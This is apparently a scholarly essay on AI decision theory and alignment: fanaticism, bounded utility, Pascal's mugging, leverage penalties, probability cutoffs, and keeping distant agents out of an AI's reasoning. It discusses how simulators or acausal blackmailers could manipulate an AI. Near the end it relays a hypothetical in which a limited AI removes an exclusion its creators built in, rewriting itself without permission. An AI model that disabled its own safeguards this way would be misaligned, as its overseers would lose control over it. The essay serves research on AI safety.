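An AI could avoid this result by combining theories in some way other than a weighted sum. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) compares four methods using the example of a firefighting robot. In a burning building, the robot can go to the room on the right and save one person, or to the room on the left, where there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped. It gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory that maximizes the expected number of lives saved, and 1% to a theory that gives it a near-absolute duty to save the person it can see.

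| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Duty to the visible victim | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |

The standard method, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each theory's score by its credence and adds up the results:

$$\text{left: }0.99(-1)+0.01(-10{,}000)=-100.99$$

$$\text{right: }0.99(-2)+0.01(-1{,}000)=-11.98$$

The robot goes right because of a theory it thinks is almost certainly false. Maximin picks the action with the highest worst-case score across the theories. It also makes the robot go right, and it ignores the robot's credences.

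Szabo and colleagues propose two methods that send the robot left. The first, a trimmed mean, removes each action's lowest and highest scores, up to a chosen share $k$ of the total credence at each end, and averages the rest. With $k$ at 10%, this removes the duty theory's scores, and the robot follows utilitarianism. The second method uses the weighted median, the score with no more than half of the credence above it and no more than half below.

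They call a method $k$-fanatical if, for any set of theories and actions, someone could add new theories with a total credence of at most $k$ that would determine the ranking by themselves, overriding the original theories. A method is Pascalian if this is possible however small $k$ is. They proved these results:

| Method | Can theories with low credence take control? |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Yes, at any positive credence |
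| Maximin | Yes, at any positive credence |
| Trimmed mean | Only if their credence exceeds the trimmed share |
| Highest median | Not with less than half of the credence |

Using the median resists fanaticism because it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose an action scores 1 under theories with 51% of the credence and −1,000 under the rest, which class it as an atrocity. The median is 1, so the AI goes ahead if doing nothing scores 0. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a serious drawback, and they favour a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise.

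Trimming works less well if an AI uses it to combine the wishes of individual people. Suppose a policy benefits 99% of people by 1 each and harms the other 1% by 10,000 each. The ordinary average is about −99, so the AI rejects the policy. If it trims 1% of the scores from each end, it removes all the victims' scores and approves the policy. This rule might remove the influence of the hateful minority in Yudkowsky's example, but it would also remove the influence of anyone the majority wanted to sacrifice.

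These methods also require a common scale for all the theories. Restricting every theory's scores to the same narrow range would stop any theory from dominating at a tiny credence. Szabo and colleagues reject this as a general solution because more really is at stake under some theories. International law, for example, prohibits torture even if it is the only way to prevent a catastrophe. None of these methods protects an AI from a believable threat, because a 2% chance of punishment is a matter of fact that may be the same under every moral theory.

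### The dispute over unbounded value

So far, a bound has seemed to be a safety measure with awkward side effects. Some philosophers think that rational agents must have one. Christiano argues for this in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* with a lottery that has both good and bad prizes. Suppose the prizes are worth $1,-3,9,-27,81$ and so on, with probabilities of $1/2,1/4,1/8,1/16,1/32$ and so on. Their contributions to the expected utility are

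$$\tfrac12-\tfrac34+\tfrac98-\tfrac{27}{16}+\tfrac{81}{32}-\dots$$

If you group the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair has a negative total, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. But if you leave the first prize on its own and group the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first prize and every pair's total are positive, so the same lottery seems better than nothing. The only assumption about combining gambles is that a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing is also worse than nothing, and that a mixture of gambles that are all better than nothing is also better than nothing.

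Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utility. He recognizes that someone who really has unbounded preferences may not be able to do this, and suggests that they stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. He later became somewhat more willing to give up the assumption about mixtures instead.

The philosopher Vann McGee offered another argument, which *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* uses in support of bounds. He showed that an agent with unbounded utility can accept a series of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. A simple version uses a fair coin, tossed until it first lands heads:

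| Bet | Outcome if the first heads is on this toss | Outcome if it is on the next toss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, on toss 1 | Lose 1 | Win 3 | 1/4 |
| Bet 2, on toss 2 | Lose 4 | Win 9 | 1/8 |
| Bet 3, on toss 3 | Lose 10 | Win 21 | 1/16 |

The series continues in the same way, and each bet has no effect if the first heads comes on any other toss. If it comes on toss 3, the agent wins 9 from the second bet and loses 10 from the third. Whichever toss it comes on, an agent that has accepted every bet loses exactly 1. Nobody can do this to an agent with bounded utility, because the stakes have to keep growing.

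Nobody can place infinitely many bets, either, and an agent that stops after finitely many has made a good deal. McGee accepted this but thought that a standard of rationality should not fail merely because the number of choices is infinite. A commenter on the post replied that some infinite series have no sum, yet mathematicians do not therefore conclude that there is a largest integer.

Unbounded value also has troubling consequences when an agent faces a single choice. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. They imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they were reckless, they would probably put almost all their resources into research on infinite value for as long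 as any doubt remained.

The main argument against bounds is that they make an agent reject excellent offers. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1% reduction in the chance that the ticket works. Each trade seems well worth making, but after 50,000 of them your chance of getting any extra life is less than one in $10^{21}$. steven0461 and Yudkowsky describe an earlier version in *Lifespan Dilemma* and conclude that avoiding the final gamble seems to require either bounding the utility function or giving up expected utility.

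Fallenstein's scale gives a fairly sensible answer. Suppose utility rises evenly with each tenfold increase in lifespan between a billion years and a googol years, and again between a googol and a googolplex. An agent that accepts the early trades will stop after about a hundred, with a 90% chance of living for a googol years. Refusing the next trade still means turning down a life ten times as long to avoid a 0.1% loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and show that anyone who is neither timid nor reckless must have intransitive preferences, preferring B to A and C to B, but not C to A.

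To support the charge of timidity, they describe a rescue machine that has a 10% chance of activating and saving 1,000 people. An improved machine saves 10,000, but in 1% of activations it saves only 999. The next saves 100,000, but only 998 in the bad case, and so on. Each machine seems clearly better than the one before. The thousandth improved machine has a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1003}$ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory might rank it no higher than the original, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

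Bounds can also produce strange choices when no probability is small. Suppose ten billion happy years already bring you very close to the upper bound, and you must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you $10^{80}$ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that you may have to choose the first toss, because the extra second of misery matters more to you than the extra happy years.

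Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible view. In his main example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people would choose the malaria charity, but Wilkinson distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million.

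He also argues that people who reject fanaticism may fail to rank options the way they already know they would after learning more. This would be a serious fault in value extrapolation, but an agent that maximizes bounded expected utility doesn't have it. If an option would have the higher expected utility whatever the agent learned, it already has the higher expected utility. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines this argument and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant places. Kosonen also finds a tension between the principles involved, since stochastic dominance and a principle about anticipating one's later preferences together imply that fanaticism is false.

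Bounded and unbounded utility functions both have serious problems, but an AI that faces threats has a practical reason to prefer a bounded one. Most of the strange choices that a bound produces arise when utility is near the bound or depend on the state of distant galaxies. An unbounded AI with a simplicity prior may have no best option even in ordinary decisions, and anyone who can describe a large enough number can influence it.

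### Deciding in advance what people value

This practical reason concerns how an AI can make decisions safely. It doesn't show whether people's values are bounded, which is one of the things an extrapolation is supposed to find out. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* appeals to introspection, and reports that each improvement to an imagined utopia adds less than the last, as though the world were approaching an optimum. In reply to McGee's argument, Yudkowsky once said that "the utility function is not up for grabs", and that he loved life without any upper limit. Both reports are sincere, and the two writers might still disagree after ideal reflection.

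If the designers impose a bound beforehand, the AI will describe Yudkowsky's wishes as bounded whatever he concludes. It may also reject gambles that everyone would accept. Kosonen shows that if value is the sum of people's well-being, a bounded theory can recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose a coin toss will give each of a thousand people ten more years of life or none, and the alternative is four more years each for certain. People who value every year equally prefer the toss, which gives them five years on average. Now let the AI's utility for a total of $T$ extra years be

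$$U(T)=100\,\frac{T}{T+1{,}000}.$$

The toss has an expected utility of about 45, compared with 80 for the guaranteed four years. The AI therefore chooses the four years, even though all thousand people prefer the toss and CEV was meant to act on such agreement.

The designers could apply the bound only to the AI's own decisions, such as which hypotheses to investigate, and leave the modelled people's values unchanged. The AI could then finish its work without a mugger diverting it. But a modelled person with unbounded values could still give in to the mugger during reflection, and an accurate AI would report the resulting wish, just as an AI that refuses threats may report the wishes of people who yield to them.

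A temporary bound, which the extrapolated result could remove, has a similar weakness. If people have unbounded values, the AI must either remove the bound and be exposed to muggings for the rest of its existence, or keep it and permanently overrule them. The AI could ask the modelled people which they would prefer, but those with unbounded values would ask it to remove the bound, because they would see a tiny chance of an enormous loss in keeping it.

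## Discounting or ignoring small probabilities

An AI could leave people's values unbounded and change how it handles probabilities instead. It could assign threats probabilities that fall as fast as their stakes rise, or ignore every outcome whose probability is below some cutoff.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson argued that the probability should fall as the stakes rise. If a stranger will save or kill $N$ people depending on what you do, you control the fates of $N$ people, and hardly anyone can be in that position. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) calls the resulting adjustment a leverage penalty. If at most 10 people can be solely responsible for any one event, and at most 10 such events can settle any one person's fate, then an agent picked at random from everyone who ever lives has at most a $100/N$ chance of controlling the fates of $N$ people.

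Multiplying that chance by $N$ gives at most 100 expected lives, whether $N$ is a thousand or $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$, but saving 100 lives is still well worth five dollars. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposed that every decision theory should limit probability times utility. Another raised the same difficulty, replying that if the limit were worth 20 happy years, a mugger could take nearly everything you own.

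Infinitely many hypotheses that each contributed 100 lives would also add up to infinity. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the Solomonoff prior's penalty for long descriptions. If hypothesis $h$ puts the fates of $N_h$ people in the AI's hands, its prior weight becomes proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(h)}}{N_h}.$$

Multiplying by $N_h$ leaves $2^{-K(h)}$, and these terms have a finite sum, so the expected utilities converge. De Blanc's proof no longer applies, because it requires a computable lower bound on each hypothesis's probability, and dividing by $N_h$ removes that bound.

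In the numerical case, suppose a stranger threatens to take one unit of utility from each of $10^{30}$ people, and the AI would otherwise give the story a probability of $10^{-20}$. The penalty lowers this to $10^{-50}$, and the expected loss is

$$10^{-50}\times10^{30}=10^{-20}.$$

Threatening $10^{300}$ people gives the same answer. The AI reports the honest result.

The penalty depends on the number of people affected. *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that it therefore does nothing if the mugger threatens to make one person suffer with an intensity of $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$. A designer could penalize large utilities directly, but Hanson's justification would no longer apply, since being able to affect one other person is not unusual.

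### Refusing to believe the evidence

Yudkowsky worried mainly that an agent with this prior could never learn that the stakes really were large. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. You refuse, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, showing the mugger at the controls of your universe. You still refuse, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take more than $10^{100}$ bits of evidence, and your senses could never supply that many. A chance rearrangement of your neurons would always be a more likely explanation for what you saw.

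The second half of the story is more worrying for an AI. A colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, whose existence would depend on what we do now, so you have to reject them however well they fit the data.

Stakes that are merely astronomical don't cause this problem. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived. The penalty gives this hypothesis a prior probability of about $10^{-68}$, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome, far less than the megabit or so that human eyes take in every second.

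For larger stakes, Yudkowsky considered letting the agent act on the evidence without believing the conclusion. If the burning sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability that he is honest rises from $1/N$ to $10^9/N$. With $N$ lives at stake, the expected gain is a billion lives, so the agent pays. The decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. But the agent pays while almost certain that the mugger is lying, and Yudkowsky was uneasy about building an AI that thinks this way.

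If Yudkowsky saw the burning sky, he would conclude that his prior was wrong. A well-calibrated agent should almost never see strong evidence for something it had given a probability of $10^{-100}$, so if it does, it probably assigned the wrong probability. The mugger then asks him to imagine the burning sky and revise his beliefs now. Yudkowsky refuses. He argues that a mind with limited computing power cannot foresee everything its beliefs imply and may wait for the real evidence.

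That excuse is weaker for an AI that can predict its own reaction. For any evidence $E$,

$$P(h)\geq P(E)\,P(h\mid E).$$

If the AI gives the burning sky a probability of $10^{-10}$, and would think there was a 1% chance that the mugger was honest after seeing it, consistency requires the AI to give his honesty a probability of at least $10^{-12}$ before seeing it. Multiplied by a googolplex lives, that is enough for the mugger to win even if the sky never burns. Yudkowsky called the problem "wide-open", although he knew of no better prior. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post in favour of priors that penalize large utilities, concedes that they would still permit some long shots and that evidence could make others worth taking again.

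The penalty also fits badly with UDT. It relies on how unlikely you are to find yourself in such a powerful position, but a UDT agent chooses its policy before it knows its position. Imagine a universe with $N$ civilizations that all build the same AI. A powerful stranger approaches one of these AIs and will destroy every other civilization unless it distorts its report. Although each AI is unlikely to be the one he approaches, a policy of complying saves almost $N$ civilizations, because he is certain to approach one of them. Hanson's argument gives no reason to think that such a universe is improbable.

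One possible way around this comes from Yudkowsky's attempt to describe a reality that would match his prior, in which each universe has a fixed amount of reality divided among its inhabitants. If the AI cared about people in proportion to their shares, no universe could contain more than a fixed amount of value. But that is very close to bounding the utility function.

### Where to put a cutoff

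Ignoring small probabilities altogether is a much older idea. Kosonen traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the original St. Petersburg gamble and wanted to treat very improbable cases as impossible, however much they paid. Later writers suggested where to draw the line:

| Writer | Cutoff | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day |
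| Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the one-day risks of death at ages 47 and 37 |
| Monton, a contemporary philosopher | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Slightly less than the chance of 50 tails in a row |

With any of these cutoffs, the AI would ignore a threat with a probability of $10^{-20}$, whatever the stakes. But the highest cutoff is about 200 billion times the lowest, and none prevents fanaticism about chances just above it. As Kosonen notes, an agent with unbounded utility and Monton's cutoff would still give up any sure finite good for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a large enough prize.

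Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, tries to derive a cutoff from the usual reason for maximizing expected utility, which is that it works well over many choices. Suppose someone offers to create $10^{100}$ happy lives, and you think there is a $10^{-21}$ chance that they will. If you accepted one such deal every second for 60 years, you would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none of them succeeded would be 0.999999999998. Sotala therefore suggests ignoring an outcome's probability if you would expect the outcome to occur less than once in a lifetime of similar choices.

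He concedes that once in a lifetime is too high a standard, because people would stop wearing seat belts. A commenter answered that any lower standard just defines the problem away. The commenter also pointed out that, under the rule, a catastrophe that strikes every 79.99 years could take over the life of someone who expects to live for 80, while one that strikes every 80.01 years would not matter. Anyone who followed the rule could also lose money in an "Inverse Lottery", in which one of 10,000 people has to pay $20,000 and the others each receive a dollar.

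An AI would have trouble deciding what counts as its lifetime. If it counts only the one report it makes at the end of the extrapolation, it should ignore a 2% chance of disaster, but if it expects to make $10^{30}$ similar decisions, it has to take seriously any probability above $10^{-30}$.

Smith (2014) defends a more permissive view in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. He uses this to put a value on the Pasadena game, a variant of the St. Petersburg gamble in which the expected payoff depends on the order the terms are added. According to Kosonen, Smith lets the probability cutoff vary between situations and says that it might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes. If it doesn't, it is no help against Bostrom's mugger, whose offer has only two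 outcomes, since he will either keep his promise or break it.

A recent preprint by Razdan, *Bounding the Long Tail*, bases Smith's cutoff on the probability that the agent's reasoning has failed through faulty hardware, corrupted software or deception. For a well-designed AI, this might be $10^{-10}$. Razdan argues that the AI should disregard any hypothesis less likely than that, because a reasoning failure would always better explain any apparent evidence for it.

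That goes too far, because an AI that watches a coin land 100 times should believe the sequence it saw, even though that sequence had a prior probability of about $10^{-30}$. A malfunction could have produced any sequence, so it does not explain this one particularly well. Razdan's argument is stronger for a mugger's story, because a deceiver is especially likely to tell the AI that enormous stakes depend on its obedience. Even so, the cutoff would offer less protection as AIs improved. Razdan recommends using several independent agents to make a shared failure less likely. That would let the group consider smaller probabilities, but it would also expose the group to less probable threats.

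In *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, Rethink Priorities prefers to justify rounding by the limits of evidence. Evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and it thinks this is sometimes a good reason to set the probability to zero. This seems right for people, who cannot tell $10^{-18}$ from $10^{-22}$. An AI with the Solomonoff prior has a definite weight for every hypothesis, so before using this justification, its designers would have to accept that those weights are meaningless at such small scales.

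### One risk or a hundred

Whether a probability falls below a cutoff depends on how the AI describes the risk. Suppose the cutoff is $10^{-10}$, and there is a $10^{-9}$ chance of losing $10^{12}$ units of utility. The expected loss is 1,000 units, so the AI would give up 10 units to prevent it. But if the AI describes the same danger as 100 separate risks, one for each way it could happen, each with a probability of $10^{-11}$, then every risk is below the cutoff and the AI would give up nothing to prevent them.

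The commenter who answered Sotala also gave the example of an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers the diseases one at a time sees no reason to eat better. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays $K$ dollars, where $K$ is a whole number chosen at random between −1 and a very large $N$. The game is worth playing, but every possible payment has a probability below the cutoff, so an agent that ignored improbable outcomes would have nothing left to consider. According to Razdan, Smith avoids this problem by never setting the cutoff above the probability of the most likely outcome.

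Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that rules for ignoring small probabilities inescapably depend on how one divides up the possibilities. This dependence gives whoever describes the possibilities influence over an AI under threat. A person who wanted the AI to overlook a danger could list the ways it might happen in great detail, so that each seems improbable enough to ignore. A threatener could instead speak only of "some distant agent" that punishes honesty, which is more likely than any particular agent. Ignoring a possibility also distorts every other bet that depends on it, as in the Inverse Lottery.

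One repair is to merge outcomes before applying the cutoff. Kosonen discusses treating outcomes as the same if they have the same utility, which would combine the 100 risks if they all led to the same loss. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* objects that this may still divide a danger too finely. If each extra second before humanity's extinction adds a little utility, extinction at each moment is a separate outcome, and the AI could ignore extinction even when its overall probability is high. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging neighbouring outcomes until their combined probability is above the cutoff. This would group the different extinction times together, but someone has to decide how different two outcomes can be and still count as neighbours.

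### Kosonen's case against discounting

The simplest version of discounting deletes every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then maximizes expected utility. Besides having the splitting problem, this version treats a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize as no better than nothing. The agent could use tiny probabilities to break ties, but Kosonen shows that it would still sometimes fail to choose an option that was certain to be at least as good and might be better.

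Kosonen finds tail discounting more plausible. The agent orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the total probability at each end, much as the trimmed mean does with moral theories. If the loss of $10^{12}$ is the worst possible outcome, the AI ignores $10^{-10}$ of its probability and keeps the other $9\times10^{-10}$. The expected loss is then 900 instead of 1,000, however many separate risks the AI divides that probability into. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* adds that this method need not ignore even a very small chance of human extinction, provided that better and worse outcomes are both likely enough to keep extinction out of the ignored ends.

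However, anyone who discounts small probabilities can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, as Kosonen (2024) also argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps*. The thesis illustrates this with two lottery tickets. Its example concerns agents that ignore whatever they know will not happen, but it also applies to agents that ignore probabilities below a cutoff. Ticket A pays a fortune if you guess all seven numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize if you guess at least five. Suppose the chance of winning is $10^{-11}$ for A and $10^{-8}$ for B, and your cutoff is $10^{-10}$. A is then worthless to you, while B is worth something.

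You hold B, and you know that if you guess five numbers correctly, someone will offer you A in exchange. By then you will have a one-in-a-thousand chance of having guessed all seven, so you will accept if the fortune is large enough. But from today's perspective, accepting would make your ticket worthless, so you pay to prevent the offer. You still hold B but have less money.

An agent that made a plan and kept to it would not need to pay, but Kosonen finds that combining such resolve with discounting also has untenable results. The problem would be especially awkward for a UDT agent, because it evaluates its policy from its prior, which assigns an extremely small probability to the exact world it lives in. If it applied a cutoff before grouping similar worlds together, it would ignore its own world.

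Kosonen concludes that these problems undermine discounting as a theory of rational choice. They give an engineer less reason to reject it, since losing a small fee to someone with two lottery tickets is much better than obeying every mugger. The splitting problem is more serious, because an AI that ignores real dangers could do far more harm than one that wastes money.

### Effects on an extrapolation

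The leverage penalty has an advantage over a bound on utility because it changes the AI's beliefs and leaves people's values alone. Extrapolation already gives the modelled people the AI's beliefs, so someone who valued every life equally could turn the mugger down. But the modelled people would also inherit any mistake in the prior. Even if the equations for dark energy were true, the AI would tell them that a future with a googolplex lives was impossible, and they would form their wishes accordingly.

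A cutoff tells people how to act on their beliefs, so imposing one on the modelled people would overrule those who think that small chances matter. A cutoff could cause problems even if everyone accepted it. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration. Everyone enjoys the excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so everyone approves, even though the bullet will probably hit somebody. If eight billion people each accepted a risk of death just below $10^{-10}$, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of them died. An AI that looked for unanimous wishes would find that everyone wanted the gun fired, and it could find the same unanimity for one such policy after another.

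Neither method offers much protection against a simulator. A threatened loss of 1,000 involves too little leverage for the penalty to reduce its probability much. A cutoff works only while the probability stays below it, and a simulator can raise the probability by running more copies. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the simulator exists, and there are $10^{15}$ unsimulated AIs. If the simulator would run one copy, the AI's chance of being that copy is about $10^{-21}$, and a cutoff of $10^{-10}$ removes the threat. If it would run $10^{12}$ copies, the chance is

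$$10^{-6}\times\frac{10^{12}}{10^{12}+10^{15}}\approx10^{-9},$$

which is above the cutoff. With no bound on utility, the simulator then needs only to threaten a loss of more than about $10^{10}$ to outweigh the cost of 10 for complying.

The AI could block this threat by ignoring any possibility whose probability falls below a cutoff, if the cutoff is above one in a million, the chance that the simulator exists. This wouldn't work if the AI favours hypotheses that contain more observers like itself. The cutoff would also make the AI ignore every other one-in-a-million danger to the people it serves.

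## Keeping distant agents out of the AI's reasoning

A probability cutoff makes the AI ignore many real dangers along with a few distant threateners. A designer could instead try to exclude only the threateners. Acausal blackmail works only if the victim models the blackmailer, so an AI that never thinks about distant agents gives them no reason to threaten it.

Yudkowsky thinks that any AI short of a fully autonomous one should probably not think about distant superintelligences at all, because if it did, its builders would have to secure it against opponents far cleverer than themselves. Probable environment hacking is one of the attacks he has in mind. He is also wary of designs in which a false belief is enough to cause a catastrophe. A distant agent might change what the AI believes about its surroundings, but it cannot control a signal that the programmers send by pressing a switch.

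### What exclusion would achieve

Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* describes a limitation that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality, or allows it only a crude model. Ideally, the AI would also not want to remove the limitation.

Knowing less can help even a very capable agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither wins anything. The AI follows a version of UDT and can simulate the person completely. The person realizes this and writes 9, which the AI predicts, so it writes 1. If the person knew the AI could not predict them, writing 9 would be a poor gamble.

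In the numerical case, an AI that never considers the threatener behaves like one that refuses every threat. So exclusion, like refusal, is better than yielding only if it prevents more than 99% of the threats that a yielding AI would face. A UDT agent can estimate whether refusal meets this condition, but an AI that cannot think about threateners has to rely on its builders' estimate, and they know far less about distant agents than the AI could find out.

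Arbital suggests that an imperfect exclusion may be good enough in practice, but that depends on how large the threatened loss can be. If no loss can exceed 1,000, lowering the AI's probability for a threat from 2% to 0.5% is enough to make it report honestly. But if the threatened loss is $10^{30}$ and the probability is $10^{-20}$, the exclusion has to make the probability a billion times smaller, so an AI with unbounded utility would need an almost perfect exclusion.

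### Building a limited AI first

Distant agents are easier to keep out of an AI's reasoning when the AI has little need to think about them. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out limited orders, such as curing cancer without harming the patients. It can ask its users what they mean, it needs only enough power for the task, and it stops when the task is done. Describing one safe task may also be much simpler than describing everything people value. Even so, according to the article, building this kind of AI would probably only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

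Yudkowsky thinks even CDT might be good enough for a first AI of this kind if the AI considers only things that are near in space, time and probability, lacks superhuman ability in some domains, and cannot rewrite itself freely. Leaving extrapolation to a later AI would therefore give researchers more time to find a decision theory that can withstand blackmail by distant agents.

Postponing extrapolation reduces the risk from distant agents but prolongs the risk from the people in charge of the AI. A task AI gives its users power for as long as they use it, whereas the builders of an autonomous AI are tempted to seize control mainly while they are developing it.

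In a discussion of Arbital's article, Christiano objected that asking humans about every important decision would soon become impractical. People would need advice from other AIs, which would need human decisions too, and the effort could grow exponentially. He preferred an AI that usually predicts what its users would say. He thought the main new catastrophic risk was that this AI might think it was in a simulation. Replacing the users with predictions could therefore expose even a limited AI to influence from simulators.

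### How the subject could return

It is hard to remove one subject from a capable mind and leave the rest intact. In Arbital's example, an excellent mathematician that must never know whether 333 is prime would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111. An AI forbidden to model your basement might build something that served the same purpose under another name, because this would help it predict the rest of the house.

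Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an article about an AI that may not model minds in detail, is more hopeful about excluding distant civilizations. Nobody has seen any aliens, so leaving them out of the AI's reasoning should do little damage to its other beliefs. That seems right for an AI that designs medicines, but an AI that studies cosmology could easily start reasoning about them again. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, points out that a universe that is flat, simply connected and much the same everywhere would be infinite and contain infinitely many advanced civilizations. The AI could reach this conclusion from measurements of the shape of space.

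If Christiano is right that distant agents could manipulate the Solomonoff prior, they could also influence an AI that never recognizes them as agents. The AI would see only a program that had predicted its observations well. To exclude these programs, the builders would need a test for every hypothesis. Arbital lists a similar test that its design might need, for whether a computation contains a person. The test would have to resist loopholes and still let through enough harmless computations for the AI to be useful. No general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will eventually do, so a safe test would have to reject every doubtful program, including many accurate ones.

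Human monitors could instead approve each subject before the AI models it, and never approve distant superintelligences. The monitors would have to be constantly vigilant, and they could not keep up if the AI proposed a new subject every second. Christiano doubted that such restrictions were worthwhile. If an AI was safe only while it didn't think about people, he took that as a sign of a deeper fault that would cause trouble some other way.

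An AI might also remove the exclusion deliberately. *For limited superintelligences epistemic exclusion is harder* describes a limited AI that reads a science fiction story about a mysterious figure who may be sending signals from outside Earth. The AI begins to wonder whether its creators are really human. It notices that something blocks it from thinking about distant superintelligences. Its creators probably added the block to protect it, but alien superintelligences might have added it to hide that they were impersonating humanity. The AI wants to serve the real humans, so it feels obliged to remove the block and investigate.

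The story assumes that the exclusion has already partly failed, since otherwise the AI could not suspect alien superintelligences of anything. It also assumes that the AI can rewrite itself without permission. An AI that reported the block to its builders and waited for an answer would be safer. But the post makes a good case that a small failure could grow, because an AI loyal to humans has a reason to finish removing the block. The author would rather make the AI's defences trustworthy than try to ensure that it never needs them, but has "no idea how to do this".

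A commenter questioned whether the danger was real. Suppose a simulator runs a trillion copies of an AI on Earth. The original cannot receive messages from the simulator, so any AI that receives one knows it is a copy. The simulator can therefore influence the original only if the original works out the simulator's demands on its own. This is a good reason to expect simple AIs to be safe from such blackmail, but it is less reassuring about an AI clever enough to work out what particular distant agents want.

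### Why extrapolation needs the excluded knowledge

Arbital's definition of CEV gives the modelled people everything the AI knows. If the AI knows nothing about distant agents, the modelled people won't either, and the design technically satisfies the definition. But the point of giving them more knowledge is to find out what they would want if they understood their situation. Someone deciding whether humanity should spread through the galaxy would want to know who else might live there, and someone who believes in a creator would want to know whether the world is a simulation.

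The modelled people would probably also rediscover the subject. Bostrom and Roko came up with their arguments about simulations and blackmail without help from an advanced AI, and the modelled people think as fast as the AI and can consider every argument. Many of the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates have already heard these ideas. To keep the subject out, the AI would have to delete their memories of those ideas and interrupt any reasoning that led back to the same conclusions. This would remove large parts of cosmology, philosophy and religion, whereas the contributor check deletes only a worry about a single vote.

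A stricter exclusion that kept the AI from modeling minds in detail would defeat the purpose of the system, because the AI could hardly work out what anyone would want on reflection. Arbital acknowledges that such an AI loses some obvious ways of finding out what people value.

The designers could postpone the subject instead of banning it. The modelled people would first decide how to respond to threats in general, then learn which threats might exist. This resembles UDT, because they would choose a policy before knowing their position. But they would need some idea of how common each kind of threatener is, and the AI would have to decide how much to tell them.

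### Bostrom's cosmic host

Excluding distant agents might also exclude good reasons for changing one's mind. Arbital advises against starting with an extrapolation that includes every thinking being in the multiverse, partly because many of them might have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's. It adds that humanity's extrapolated wishes could still favour including them. Bostrom thinks people and their AIs may have strong reasons to take such beings into account.

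Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be simulators, civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligences or gods, and he thinks such a host probably exists. It could influence agents in places it doesn't control by predicting what they will do and changing its own behaviour in response, since they may care how it behaves. A blackmailer could use the same mechanism, but he thinks it might also support shared norms.

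Following the host's norms could be prudent, since the host might then treat people better. There could also be moral reasons to follow them. For example, if several people sharing a sleeping compartment with a traveller want the window open, the traveller may have a duty to leave it open, even if strong enough to close it. If moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, the host may also know more about them than humans do. Bostrom therefore wants any superintelligence that people build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with the host and respects its norms.

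His argument has mixed implications for postponing extrapolation. He tentatively thinks the host would dislike delays that made people less likely to ever build a superintelligence. If a delay didn't make this less likely, the host might prefer people to solve alignment first. People could also keep resources in reserve until they could hear from the host directly or knew nearly as much as it did. However, some prudential reasons for following the norms may depend on uncertainty that later knowledge would remove, much as people may accept fairer rules before they know their own position.

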